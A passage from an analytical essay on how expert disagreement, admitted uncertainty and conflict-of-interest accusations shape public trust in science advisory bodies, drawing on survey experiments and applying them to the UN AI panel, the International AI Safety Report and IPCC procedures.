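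Disagreement among experts can either weaken or strengthen public support for an advisory body. Someone who can't tell which of two scientists is right may decide that a panel of scientists is worthless, or may want one even more to sort out who is right.

The example assumes that the experts answer independently. But AI researchers read the same papers and often work for the same few companies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it is in the example.

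### Whom people blame

People seem to explain expert disagreement differently depending on who they are. For *Public perceptions of expert disagreement*, Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues (2015) asked 342 Americans to rate seven forecasts each from a pool of 56, on subjects such as bird flu, unemployment and sea level. Participants rated how often experts disagree about each forecast, how competent and how biased those experts are, and how complex and random the subject is. The researchers averaged the ratings for each forecast and examined which traits were associated with more perceived disagreement. They ran this analysis separately for people above and below the median on tests of numeracy and reasoning, and for people who said they knew more or less about the subject.

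| Group | What went with more perceived disagreement | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Lower test scores | Less competent experts (−0.35) | 11% |
| Higher test scores | A more complex subject (0.21), more biased experts (0.20), more randomness (0.18) | 46% |
| Say they know little about the subject | Less competent experts (−0.41) | 20% |
| Say they know more about the subject | More biased experts (0.37) | 25% |

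Only the people with higher test scores clearly took the subject's difficulty into account, as they should by the reasoning in the worked example, and they also suspected bias. People who thought they knew a subject linked disagreement to bias and not to difficulty. If the same holds for AI, people who follow the debate closely won't necessarily become more forgiving of it. They may shift from doubting the experts' competence to doubting their motives, for instance by pointing to critics with a financial stake.

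These are correlations, though, and participants did not have to say why experts disagree. Someone who already thinks economists are incompetent may expect them to disagree for that reason. Many people also seem to hold several explanations at once. Dieckmann and colleagues note that when Americans were asked in an earlier survey why experts disagree, 55% chose all three explanations offered (incompetence, self-interest and lack of scientific knowledge).

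For *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement*, Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues asked experts and educated non-experts much the same questions in early 2017. They surveyed 3,367 people, including climate scientists, astrophysicists who study cosmic rays, students in Dublin and graduates of the University at Buffalo. The astrophysicists judged disagreement in their own field, and everyone else judged it in climate science.

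| Question | Climate scientists | Students | Graduates | Astrophysicists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much experts disagree (0–3) | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Political ideology as a cause (0–4) | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Financial incentives as a cause (0–4) | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Difficulty of getting data as a cause (0–4) | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

The astrophysicists reported the most disagreement but blamed politics and money the least. They mostly blamed the difficulty of getting good data. So even a lot of disagreement doesn't have to make people suspicious of each other's motives, at least among colleagues in a field with no political stakes. Climate scientists, who were also judging their colleagues, gave ideology a much larger role.

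In the survey by Beebe and colleagues, students rated their trust in climate scientists at 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 3 and graduates rated theirs at 2.5, compared with 2.7 for scientists in other areas. These ratings seem inconsistent with the paper's conclusion that the non-experts' answers "point to a crisis of trust" in climate scientists. Different people answered the questions about causes and about trust, but they came from the same two groups, so educated people can apparently think money drives many scientific disputes and still trust scientists. However, people who have been to university and volunteer for a survey about science probably trust scientists more than most.

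The study also goes against the claim that people who see experts disagree conclude that nobody knows the answer, which is one step in the argument that debate erodes legitimacy. Students and graduates tended to reject the idea that persistent disagreement about climate change may mean there is no correct theory (2.9 and 3.2 on a seven-point scale). They were neutral on whether it may mean that scientists' methods are unreliable.

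### Civil criticism and insults

Chinn and Hart (2022), in *Can't You All Just Get Along?*, tested how disagreement affects trust by varying it in news stories about scientific findings that were not politically controversial. According to Van Witsen, in *Scientists behaving badly*, 1,995 Americans read three stories, each of which had three versions. In the first version, a large majority of researchers agreed with the finding. The second said that other studies contradicted it. The third described the same conflict but added an outside scientist who called the study garbage and its authors idiots.

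Readers trusted the scientists most when they agreed, less when they disagreed politely and least when there were insults. This applied both to the scientists who had done the research and to those who commented on it, so a scientist who insults a colleague probably loses trust too. The finding matters for AI because people in the online debate have taken to calling each other "doomers" and "accelerationists", as Field notes.

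Trust in science as a whole fell less, and insulting disagreement lowered it no more than polite disagreement did. Van Witsen nevertheless says there is "no question" that uncivil disagreement erodes trust in science. If this finding also holds for AI, more civil debate would protect the reputations of individual scientists but do little for trust in science as a whole.

However, Chinn and Hart compared disagreement with agreement, and no group read about the finding without hearing what other scientists thought. Some of the difference might therefore come from agreement raising trust rather than disagreement lowering it. The topics may matter too. Readers probably expect a right answer when a study covers an uncontroversial topic, which is when disagreement should do the most harm, according to the worked example. They might be more forgiving of disagreement about what AI will do in ten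 years, but Chinn and Hart didn't test any such predictions.

### How two quotations can hide a lopsided split

The newcomer in the worked example hears from only two experts. Newspaper readers often do too, even when there are hundreds of experts and nearly all of them agree. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether telling people how many experts are on each side corrects the impression that two opposing quotations leave.

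The Canadian news site The Narwhal reported that Koehler used the opinions of a panel of economists convened by the University of Chicago. On whether a carbon tax would cut emissions, 93 agreed, 5 were uncertain and 2 disagreed. On whether a higher minimum wage would make it harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 38 agreed, 27 were uncertain and 36 disagreed. All participants saw these counts, and some also read a comment from one economist on each side. They then rated how much the economists agreed with each other, regardless of their own views on the issue.

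Participants who read the two economists' comments saw less difference between the near-unanimous question and the divided one. This was a mistake, because the count already included both economists' opinions. Koehler found the same effect with film critics' opinions of unnamed films, so it can't come only from people's existing views on economics.

In three experiments on climate change, Imundo (2021) found that reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of how far experts agree, even when a mainstream view appeared next to it. Whether the contrarian had relevant expertise made no difference. If the same is true of AI, an investor or a novelist who dismisses the risks on television could make AI scientists look more divided than they are.

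Imundo's co-author, Rapp, is more hopeful than Koehler about the remedy. Imundo and Rapp found that readers of opposing views gave less weight to climate change deniers when reminded of the broader consensus, according to Northwestern University (2022). This is compatible with Koehler's result. Koehler compared people who saw the count and the quotations with people who saw only the count, and found that the quotations still did harm. A reminder seems to help, but not enough to cancel the effect of the quotations.

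No count of expert opinion on AI is as clear as the economists' 93 to 2. The nearest is probably the 77% in Field's survey, but the sample was small and nine out of ten people invited didn't reply. This makes it harder to correct an editor who invites one worried scientist and one sceptic, and on some questions the editor may not be far wrong. Field's respondents were close to evenly divided, for instance, on whether catastrophic risks are overstated.

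These experiments on false balance show that people misjudge what experts think. This could lower trust in the experts if people blame them for a division that mostly doesn't exist, but none of the experiments measured trust.

### What agreement teaches people

If disagreement lowers trust, an expert body might want to appear as united as possible. *Learning from and about scientists* (Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) tested how 2,545 American participants react to different levels of agreement. Of these, 847 were in a control group that received no extra information about climate science. Each participant imagined that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% and then 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans are changing the climate. At each level, participants reported how much they believed the claim themselves and rated how skilled and how biased the scientists were.

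In the control group, belief rose by about 0.24 points on a 100-point scale for every extra point of consensus, or about 12 points between the lowest level and the highest. People rated the scientists in the majority as more skilled but also more biased.

Agreement among experts is a sign of skill only if people can rule out that the experts are just following each other or somebody else. Suppose the worked example also includes a captured field, whose experts all give the same answer whatever the evidence, and that good, poor and captured fields are equally likely. When two experts agree, the chance that the field is good rises from 33% to only 35%, while the chance that it's captured rises from 33% to 43%.

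In the experiment, 54% of participants believed in human-caused climate change less at 99% agreement than at 97%. This is weak evidence that near-unanimity makes most people suspicious, because a two-point rise in consensus should raise belief by only about half a point. People can't report their beliefs that precisely, so careless answers alone could produce nearly as many falls as rises. The better evidence is that about a quarter of participants believed the claim less at 99% agreement than at 50%, so near-unanimity may well make these people more doubtful.

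It is uncertain how much of the effect of scientific consensus on belief comes from improving the scientists' image. Changes in how people saw the scientists accounted for 45% of the effect in the main sample, but 40% and 9% in two further samples. Participants also answered hypothetical questions one after another, which made the changes in consensus much more obvious than they would be in the news.

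Two other groups read a paragraph about climate science before answering. One group read about the field's long history, which raised belief by about 2.4 points and the perceived skill of the majority by about 2.1. The other read about how scientific institutions guard against bias, which had little effect on how biased people thought the scientists were. This fits Schmidt's claim that people mostly fail to notice good process. Reading one paragraph is a mild test, but the result suggests that an AI panel shouldn't expect describing its rules to protect it from suspicion.

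### From doubt to lost support

Even a small sceptical minority can reduce support for action. In *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) varied what 1,000 Americans were told about how far scientists agreed on an environmental problem. Modest disagreement made people doubt that the problem existed and lowered support for dealing with it. Support was highest among people who heard nothing about the scientific debate. Aklin and Urpelainen infer that people assume nearly all scientists agree until they hear otherwise.

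People don't expect near-total agreement among experts on every subject. In the experiment by Orchinik and colleagues, participants thought on average that 78% of climate scientists agreed about human-caused climate change, and only 12% of participants put the figure at 95% or more. Years of public argument may have lowered their expectations. Many people have now heard scientists argue about AI too, so one more sceptic probably surprises them less. If so, news that AI scientists agree on something might raise support more than news of disagreement lowers it, though nobody seems to have tested this.

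Cause and effect are harder to establish outside experiments. Using a national survey from March 2012, McCright (2013) confirmed that people's support for climate policy is linked to how much they think scientists agree. But people's politics also affected how much agreement they perceived, so the link may partly reflect what they wanted to believe.

Support for a policy differs from support for an institution. A voter might oppose a law on AI because scientists disagree about the danger, and for the same reason want the UN AI panel to continue. The survey by Beebe and colleagues weakly suggests that people can tolerate some disagreement. Students and graduates perceived more disagreement among climate scientists than the scientists themselves did, but they still generally agreed that the science is settled enough to base policy on. None of these studies measured whether people wanted to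 keep an expert body or thought it had a right to be heard.

The worked example does suggest that disagreement is most dangerous for such bodies when the question seems easy to settle. Most people presumably realise that nobody can be sure what AI will be able to do in 2035, so two members of the UN AI panel could disagree about that without doing the panel much harm. But whether a particular model can help an amateur make a pathogen sounds like something a competent tester could find out. If AISI and its American counterpart tested the same model and published opposite results, many people would conclude that one of them was incompetent or biased, even though such tests are hard to run and interpret. Explaining beforehand how uncertain the results are might limit the damage, as long as admitting uncertainty doesn't itself reduce trust in the body.

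## How a panel reports its own uncertainty and dissent

Suppose a panel of ten experts has to say how likely a serious AI accident is by 2030. Six members put the chance at 10% and four put it at 50%. The panel could publish one agreed sentence, such as "an accident is possible", which all ten can sign because it commits them to almost nothing. It could average the estimates to get 26%, which no member believes. It could choose a word from a fixed scale, but "unlikely" would suit the six and not the four. A range of 10% to 50% covers every estimate, but readers will probably assume most members are near the middle. A recorded vote of six to four would show the split, and a statement by the minority would also explain it.

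### How the IPCC agrees on its wording

Governments approve the outline of an IPCC report and nominate experts, and a bureau of scientists picks the authors. Outside experts review the first draft. Experts and governments then review a second draft and a draft summary for policymakers. The authors have to answer every comment in writing, and the IPCC publishes both the comments and the answers. The 2021 volume on the physical science of climate change drew more than 78,000 comments.

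Authors settle the wording of their chapters by discussion, without voting. For each main finding, they rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Together these ratings give a level of confidence, from very low to very high. If they can also estimate a probability, they use fixed terms for it. "Virtually certain" means at least 99%, "very likely" at least 90%, "likely" at least 66% and "about as likely as not" 33% to 66%. "Unlikely" means at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%.

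Once the authors have finished, delegates from the member governments meet them to approve the summary line by line. The chair puts a sentence on a screen and asks for comments. A delegate who dislikes it can propose other words, and the authors say whether the new wording is consistent with the underlying chapters. If the delegates can't agree, a smaller group works on the sentence and brings back a new version. The sentence passes once nobody objects. Governments accept the long report as a whole, without editing it line by line, and the authors correct it where it no longer matches the summary. If consensus is impossible, the IPCC's rules let governments have their differing views recorded.

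A government that has approved every sentence of a summary will find it hard to dismiss the summary later. But the easiest way to settle a dispute over a sentence is often to delete it. In 2014, several governments objected to figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, and the figures were removed from the summary of the volume on cutting emissions. The longer report kept them, but someone who read only the summary would not have known there was a dispute.

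Scientists can also leave things out without pressure from governments. In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. Its scientists couldn't agree on how much a faster flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica might add, so they left it out of the range. They disclosed this, but a hurried reader could easily take 59 centimetres for the worst case. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer et al., 2007) argued that governments by then needed a full account of the uncertainty more than further consensus.

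The fixed terms also have problems. "Medium confidence" can mean that the evidence is thin or that experts read good evidence differently, and a reader can't tell which from the label alone. A 2010 review, conducted after errors were discovered in the 2007 report, found that some authors had attached "high confidence" to statements with little evidence. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu et al., 2014) found that people in 24 countries took the terms to be less extreme than the IPCC intends. They read "very likely", for example, as less than 90%. Printing the numbers next to the words helped.

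### What the two AI reports do with disagreement

The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), doesn't need any government's approval. Reviewers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations comment on a draft, and the writers take up their comments "where appropriate". Bengio, as chair, has ultimate responsibility for the text, but the report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent his views or those of any other individual involved.

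The writers handle disagreement best where they explain its source. They report that some economists expect new work to make up for the jobs AI automates, while others expect much lower employment and wages. The two groups disagree partly about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and about whether new kinds of work will appear. This is more useful to a minister than a range of forecasts, because she can watch for evidence on either question. The writers also list evidence gaps by subject, and they present four scenarios for AI in 2030, from stagnation to faster progress, instead of one forecast.

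Bengio and colleagues are much less open about disagreement among themselves, saying only that contributors "differ on some points". The report's senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the statement on extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who has argued that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity. Both presumably objected to something in the drafts, but a reader can't find out what.

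The UN AI panel has a stronger duty to be open about disagreement because its mandate is to document both scientific consensus and disagreements. But it was also under pressure to present a single view. At the launch, Guterres hoped for "an authoritative reference point", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). Mila, Bengio's research institute, wrote that the co-chairs described their report as a common baseline for governments.

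The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) has no confidence scale, recorded votes or minority statements. Its disclaimer says the report reflects a "broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" must be a slip for "unanimous". The same slip appears in *Governing AI for Humanity*, by the earlier UN AI Advisory Body, so the panel probably adapted that disclaimer. The panel changed the earlier group's "majority consensus", which at least implies a minority, to "broad consensus".

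The panel is more candid about gaps in the evidence. It lists seven areas in which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, productivity and how much AI helps terrorists make biological weapons. It also reports widely differing economic forecasts. Some economists expect AI to add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, while in one scenario of full automation output rises tenfold and wages fall sharply. The panel offers its list only as a set of examples, but the list omits loss of control, the subject on which respondents to Field's survey split into two camps.

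In places the panel turns an unsettled question into a finding. It notes that employment among young Americans in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. It treats this contrast as evidence that the same technology has different results under different institutions. Bengio and colleagues divide much the same research by age. They report that studies in both the US and Denmark found no link between AI and overall employment, while several other studies found a decline among workers early in their careers. If they are right, much of the contrast may be between young workers and all workers rather than between the two countries. The panel concedes 27 pages later that current research doesn't allow a clear conclusion about jobs.

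Its treatment of elections is similarly uneven. In one chapter the panel refers to documented cases of elections that deepfakes "heavily influenced". In a later case study it writes more cautiously that some experts see AI-enabled interference in recent elections and others contest this. An official who read only the first passage would be more certain than the panel is.

A week after publication, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, accused the panel of presenting a "smoothed broad consensus". They think disagreement among forty experts from different disciplines and regions is normal, and that an independent panel is valuable largely because it can show where the disputes are. They want the panel to say what counts as consensus and how it treats minority positions, to publish records of its deliberations,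 and to set out competing views with calibrated confidence terms. (They also question the panel's independence, which is a separate matter.)

The criticism is about half right. The panel acknowledges disagreement in the research literature, and describes the disagreement on economics in some detail. But it doesn't report how its own members divide, and the passages on jobs and elections show that smoothing over disagreement has affected the substance too. Dignum served on the earlier UN group, whose disclaimer was no more informative. That doesn't weaken her argument, but it suggests that the wording is customary at the UN rather than an attempt by this panel to conceal a quarrel. The panel has time to change its approach, since the UN expects its first comprehensive report in 2027.

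### A conference as a place to build consensus

Both AI reports mostly summarise agreement and disagreement that already exist. Bommasani (2025) argues in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that nobody has the job of producing agreement, and that the NeurIPS conference should take it on. He distinguishes between generating evidence, synthesising it and forming consensus. He considers the International AI Safety Report, which he helped to write, the best available synthesis, but thinks it shouldn't be given more work because it already takes more than a hundred people many months. He thinks the AI summits are too political, and cites the change from Vice President Kamala Harris's concern with the full range of AI risks in 2023 to Vance's rejection of the subject in 2025.

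NeurIPS drew more than 16,000 people from many fields and countries in 2024. Bommasani considers a process legitimate if its participants are scientists and any scientist can easily join, and he thinks NeurIPS meets this standard better than a small appointed board. He wants NeurIPS to follow the IPCC by reaching agreement through argument instead of votes, and by describing alternative interpretations where participants can't agree.

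He admits that the AI industry funds much of NeurIPS and supplies many of the people who attend and run it, but he expects conflict-of-interest rules to handle this. The harder problem may be that researchers don't agree. The researchers Field surveyed, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, were almost evenly divided on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. A consensus process might at least establish whether they disagree about evidence or about the meaning of "overstated". It would help less on jobs, because few labour economists go to NeurIPS.

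Bommasani, who wrote before the UN AI panel existed, warns that consensus can fragment when groups try to establish it in parallel. If NeurIPS now issued a statement on loss of control that differed from the panel's, governments would have two authorities to choose from.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Panels that smooth over doubt in their reports may fear that it will put readers off. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, which covers five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. Participants read a figure on a subject such as unemployment, migration or global warming, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

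Readers noticed the uncertainty, but it only slightly lowered their trust in the figures and the source, and mostly when the researchers expressed it in words. A range shows readers how wrong the figure could be, whereas "somewhat higher or lower" leaves them to guess. The UN panel's disclaimer has the same weakness, because readers learn that members don't endorse every point but can't tell whether the exceptions are trivial.

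In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*, Petersen and colleagues (2021) had more than 13,000 Americans and Danes read about a vaccine. The information was either vague and reassuring, specific about the vaccine's good features, or specific about its bad ones. Specific information about its bad features made people less willing to take the vaccine but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. An AI panel has less to lose from candour because it isn't promoting anything like a vaccine. A government that wants the public to adopt AI might still prefer the panel to be vague, but this evidence suggests that vagueness wouldn't make people more willing to adopt it.

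A scientist's manner also matters for trust. *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,034 participants in total. In the first, a survey of 298 people, those who thought scientists more aware of the limits of their knowledge also trusted them more (a correlation of 0.62). Liberals saw more of this humility in scientists than conservatives did, but the link with trust held after the researchers controlled for politics.

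In the second study, 317 people read about a fictional Dr Susan Moore and her research on treatments for long COVID. One group also read a colleague's praise for her willingness to admit when she didn't yet know something. Another read the colleague's comment that she was not afraid to assert what she knew. A control group read only about the research.

| Version of the article | Trust in the scientist | Belief in her research |
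|---|---|---|
| Humble | 6.43 | 4.85 |
| No description of her manner | 6.17 | 5.00 |
| Not humble | 5.62 | 4.45 |

When Dr Moore showed a lack of humility, readers trusted her about 0.6 of a standard deviation less than the control group did. When she showed humility, they trusted her more than the control group did, but the difference was less than half as large and wasn't statistically significant. They also didn't believe her research any more than the control group did. Koetke and colleagues' results therefore give experts a stronger reason to avoid arrogance than to display humility. In further experiments, on psychology and climate science, participants again favoured the humble scientist over the arrogant one.

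A panel may still do itself harm by revealing a split among its members. A scientist who gives a range or admits a gap is still giving one message, whereas a minority statement shows readers that some experts think others are wrong. In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (2020), Gustafson and Rice found that error ranges and probabilities mostly had neutral or positive effects, but disagreement between scientists tended to have negative ones. Chinn and Hart's experiment with polite and rude critics suggests the same.

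### Published dissent in courts and committees

Courts have published dissents for centuries, and political scientists have tested how dissents affect public opinion. In *Courting the Public* (2009), Zink, Spriggs and Scott varied the size of the majority in reports of US Supreme Court decisions. People were more willing to agree with and accept a unanimous decision than a divided one, even when it went against their ideology. In *Judicial Consensus and Public Opinion* (2014), Salamone found that unanimity helps mainly in cases the public cares little about; on prominent issues, most people have already taken a side.

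These results apply only partly to expert panels. A court has to decide, and its dissenters can reassure the losing side that someone heard its argument. People may also expect judges to differ about law and values, but expect scientists to find the right answer. If so, a split over a question of fact would hurt a panel more than a split decision hurts a court. A split over how much risk a society should accept would probably hurt the panel less, since that is closer to what judges argue about.

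Central banks offer a closer comparison, because their committees consist of experts who forecast under uncertainty. The Bank of England publishes how each member of its Monetary Policy Committee voted on interest rates. *Is the MPC's Voting Record Informative about Future UK Monetary Policy?* (Gerlach-Kristen, 2004) found that dissenting votes helped to predict later changes in rates. If several members of the UN AI panel thought its estimate of some danger was too low, publishing their dissent could similarly warn governments that the next report might raise it.

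But publicity can also discourage dissent. The US Federal Reserve agreed in 1993 to release transcripts of its rate-setting meetings after five years. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel both to publish records of its deliberations and to make disagreement visible. These aims may conflict, because members might say less if the panel published everything they said. The panel could avoid this by keeping its discussions private and publishing only the final positions, with reasons.

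### The case against openness

The philosopher Stephen John argues, as a more basic objection, that openness can make people stop trusting claims that deserve trust (*Epistemic Trust and the Ethics of Science Communication*, 2018). Most people can't check scientific claims, so they judge whether scientists behave as good scientists should. But many have a false picture of good science. They may think, for instance, that scientists read conclusions off the data without using judgement or values. Scientists don't work that way, even when their results are reliable, so people who see how the work is done may conclude that the scientists cheated.

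John's example is the 2009 theft of emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia. The emails showed scientists being rude about critics and discussing how best to present a graph. Official inquiries found no fabricated data, but the messages looked like proof of fraud to anyone who imagined science as a neutral procedure. The same could happen to the UN AI panel. If a member wrote that a paragraph on biological weapons "will be misread, so cut it", and a newspaper published the message, ordinary editing would look like a cover-up.

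The obvious reply to John is to correct the false picture instead of hiding the reality. He could answer that this takes years, while a panel has to publish its report now. Orchinik and colleagues' experiment gives his pessimism some support, because a paragraph about safeguards against bias hardly changed how biased people thought climate scientists were.

Another reply is that there are different kinds of openness. Kevin Elliott's *A Taxonomy of Transparency in Science* (2022) distinguishes them by what scientists disclose, to whom and for what purpose. Given these distinctions, John's argument is much stronger against releasing raw emails than against publishing a written account of why members disagree. O'Neill has long warned that large amounts of unsorted information can confuse people without helping them decide whom to trust. She would ask whether readers can use what a panel discloses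 to judge its claims, which is easier with a minority statement that gives reasons than with a thousand pages of transcripts.

It is also unclear how wrong the public's picture of science is. Most participants in Orchinik and colleagues' experiment didn't expect climate scientists to be close to unanimous, and the students and graduates Beebe and colleagues surveyed mostly didn't take lasting disagreement as a sign that there is no right answer. People may still have mistaken ideas about values and judgement in science, but these studies give little reason to think an orderly account of a split would shock them.

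A panel also can't count on keeping its disagreements private. The East Anglia emails did their damage when they leaked to people who had been told nothing about how such discussions go. Members of the UN panel can give interviews. If one revealed next year that a quarter of the panel had opposed its conclusion on loss of control, the words "broad consensus" would look much worse than a minority statement in the report would have.

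## Charges of bias and conflict of interest

Unlike a scientific objection, an accusation of bias is something people can act on without understanding the science. Someone who doesn't know whether AI agents could escape human control can still understand that a scientist who warns about it takes money from a donor worried about that risk, or that a scientist who plays it down works for Google. Either may be a conflict of interest, which is a tie, usually financial or professional, that could bias an expert's judgement.

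Suppose a listener thinks a new AI model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and that an honest expert judges such things correctly 80% of the time. If the expert calls the model dangerous, she should think it 80% likely that he is right. Then a critic tells her who funds the expert, and she decides there is a 50% chance that he would call any model dangerous, whatever the evidence. On that assumption, he would warn about 90% of dangerous models (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) and 60% of safe ones (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1). Her estimate should therefore fall to 60% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6)). The warning now raises her estimate by 10 percentage points instead of 30, although she hasn't examined any tests of the model.

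Even the strongest accusation can only take her back to 50%, because it isn't evidence that the model is safe. It also shouldn't reduce her trust in anything the expert says against his donor's wishes. If he had called the model safe, she would have as much reason to believe him as before the accusation, since his donor wanted him to say the opposite. In a public dispute, people may well ignore both points and stop listening to him.

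### What accusations do to belief

*The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) compared six ways of attacking a scientist's claim, first with 439 American students and then with 199 American adults. Participants read twelve claims on invented or obscure subjects, for instance that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Six claims stood alone, and each of the other six came with a different attack. Participants rated their attitude to each claim on a six-point scale. The table gives the change from the average rating of the same claim without an attack.

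| What participants learned | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier study | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| The scientist fabricated data in this study | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| The study had a serious flaw, such as no control group | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| Other researchers consider the scientist sloppy | −0.15 | −0.12 |
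| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | −0.07 | −0.07 |

The conflict of interest did about as much damage as fraud or a flawed study, and the differences were not significant in either experiment. The two attacks on competence had no significant effect.

These results probably overstate the effect of a looser financial tie. Participants read the accusation as fact, with no reply, and in the foot powder example the scientist was a paid consultant to the company that made the powder. A grant from a foundation whose founder made his money in technology is a much weaker reason for suspicion. Barnes and colleagues measured belief in the scientists' claims, but not trust in the scientists or their institutions.

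Critics of experts can also have conflicts of interest. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025), three groups of 105 to 110 people read sixteen short news articles. In each, a scientist made a claim and someone else called it debatable. Some critics worked outside the relevant field, and some had a vested interest, such as a job with a maker of weight-loss pills. Participants trusted the original scientist more when the critic worked outside the field, by 0.5 to 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10. When the critic had a vested interest, trust in the scientist rose by only 0.27 points among psychology students and did not change significantly in the other two groups, an international online sample and an Australian one.

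In about 12 of the 16 articles, the Australian participants correctly judged whether the critic had a conflict of interest. Guessing would give 8, though they did better on expertise (about 14). They also trusted critics with a conflict of interest about one point less (3.96 against 4.95), but this did not help the scientist under attack. If the same happens with AI, the UN AI panel would gain little by pointing out that a hostile investor owns shares in an AI company. It would gain more by showing that he isn't an expert, if that is true.

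### The UN AI panel's funders and missing declarations

The UN was short of money when it set up the panel. Asked how it would pay, Guterres said there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding", according to the United Nations. In its first report the panel named its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy created by the founder of eBay. Tucker and colleagues, of Umeå University in Sweden, object that the panel gave no amounts or conditions and didn't separate money from help in kind. The panel also published no declarations of its members' interests.

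According to the UN's *FAQ* on its AI panel, members must disclose every financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, so the declarations may well exist. But in the FAQ the UN doesn't promise to make these disclosures public or explain what happens when a member has a conflict. The Council on Foreign Relations traces such gaps to the negotiations, in which governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, an assembly of all member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest. The AI panel's founding resolution didn't set out a process for writing such rules.

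Tucker and colleagues made five proposals. Three concern how the panel reaches and reports its conclusions, including how it handles disagreement. The other two are for governments and the UN secretariat. The first is that the UN should publish all members' full declarations of interests and the amount and conditions of every donation, and have a standing committee that can require members to withdraw from work in which they have an interest. The second is that it should fund the panel from pooled contributions, so that no government's money goes to a particular output, and separate the science from the panel's secretariat.

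The panel's secretariat is in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policies to promote. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that governments hadn't wanted to give that office the job. The UN responds that the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work and that the findings don't need UN approval. If that holds in practice, the panel is more independent than the IPCC, whose summaries governments approve line by line.

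Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture, and they don't doubt the members' integrity. They name their own laboratory's funders, the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation, but don't give amounts either. Omitting amounts is normal for an opinion article, but it shows how little detail people in the field usually expect.

On 25 September, Nafeez Ahmed made a stronger accusation in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026). He alleged that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies whose systems it assesses. According to the title, the UN acknowledged conflicts, but the UN doesn't seem to have published such a statement and no other outlet seems to have reported one, so it is hard to know what the UN conceded. An official might have meant that some members have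 serious conflicts, or only that they had declared possible conflicts for the panel to manage.

Some such ties are public. The UN's *Panel Members* page lists Bengio as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that researches safer AI. LawZero's early donors included Jaan Tallinn, who led an investment round in Anthropic in 2021, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. It isn't obvious which way these ties would bias anyone. An investor in Anthropic gains when its products sell, but Tallinn also funds research by people who think such products could be catastrophic. To show bias, a critic would have to find a passage that the evidence doesn't support and that serves the donor. An undisclosed tie is a good reason to look for such a passage but doesn't show that one exists.

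### Charges from opposite directions

Critics disagree about which way AI experts are biased. Some believe experts exaggerate catastrophic risk because this suits AI companies or safety-minded donors. Byline Times (2023) made that charge against the Bletchley Park summit and the British taskforce that became AISI. It argued that technology bosses gain from talk of doom because it distracts people from the harm their companies already do and helps them shut out new rivals. It added that members of the effective altruism movement, many of whom see AI as a threat to humanity's survival, fund much of the research on these risks.

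People who only write about AI face the same accusation. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reports that critics of effective altruism singled out the Tarbell Center, which funds journalism fellowships, because of its donors. The centre replied that it keeps a "strict firewall" between its funding and its fellows' work. Readers have no easy way to verify that separation, though they can check the articles themselves.

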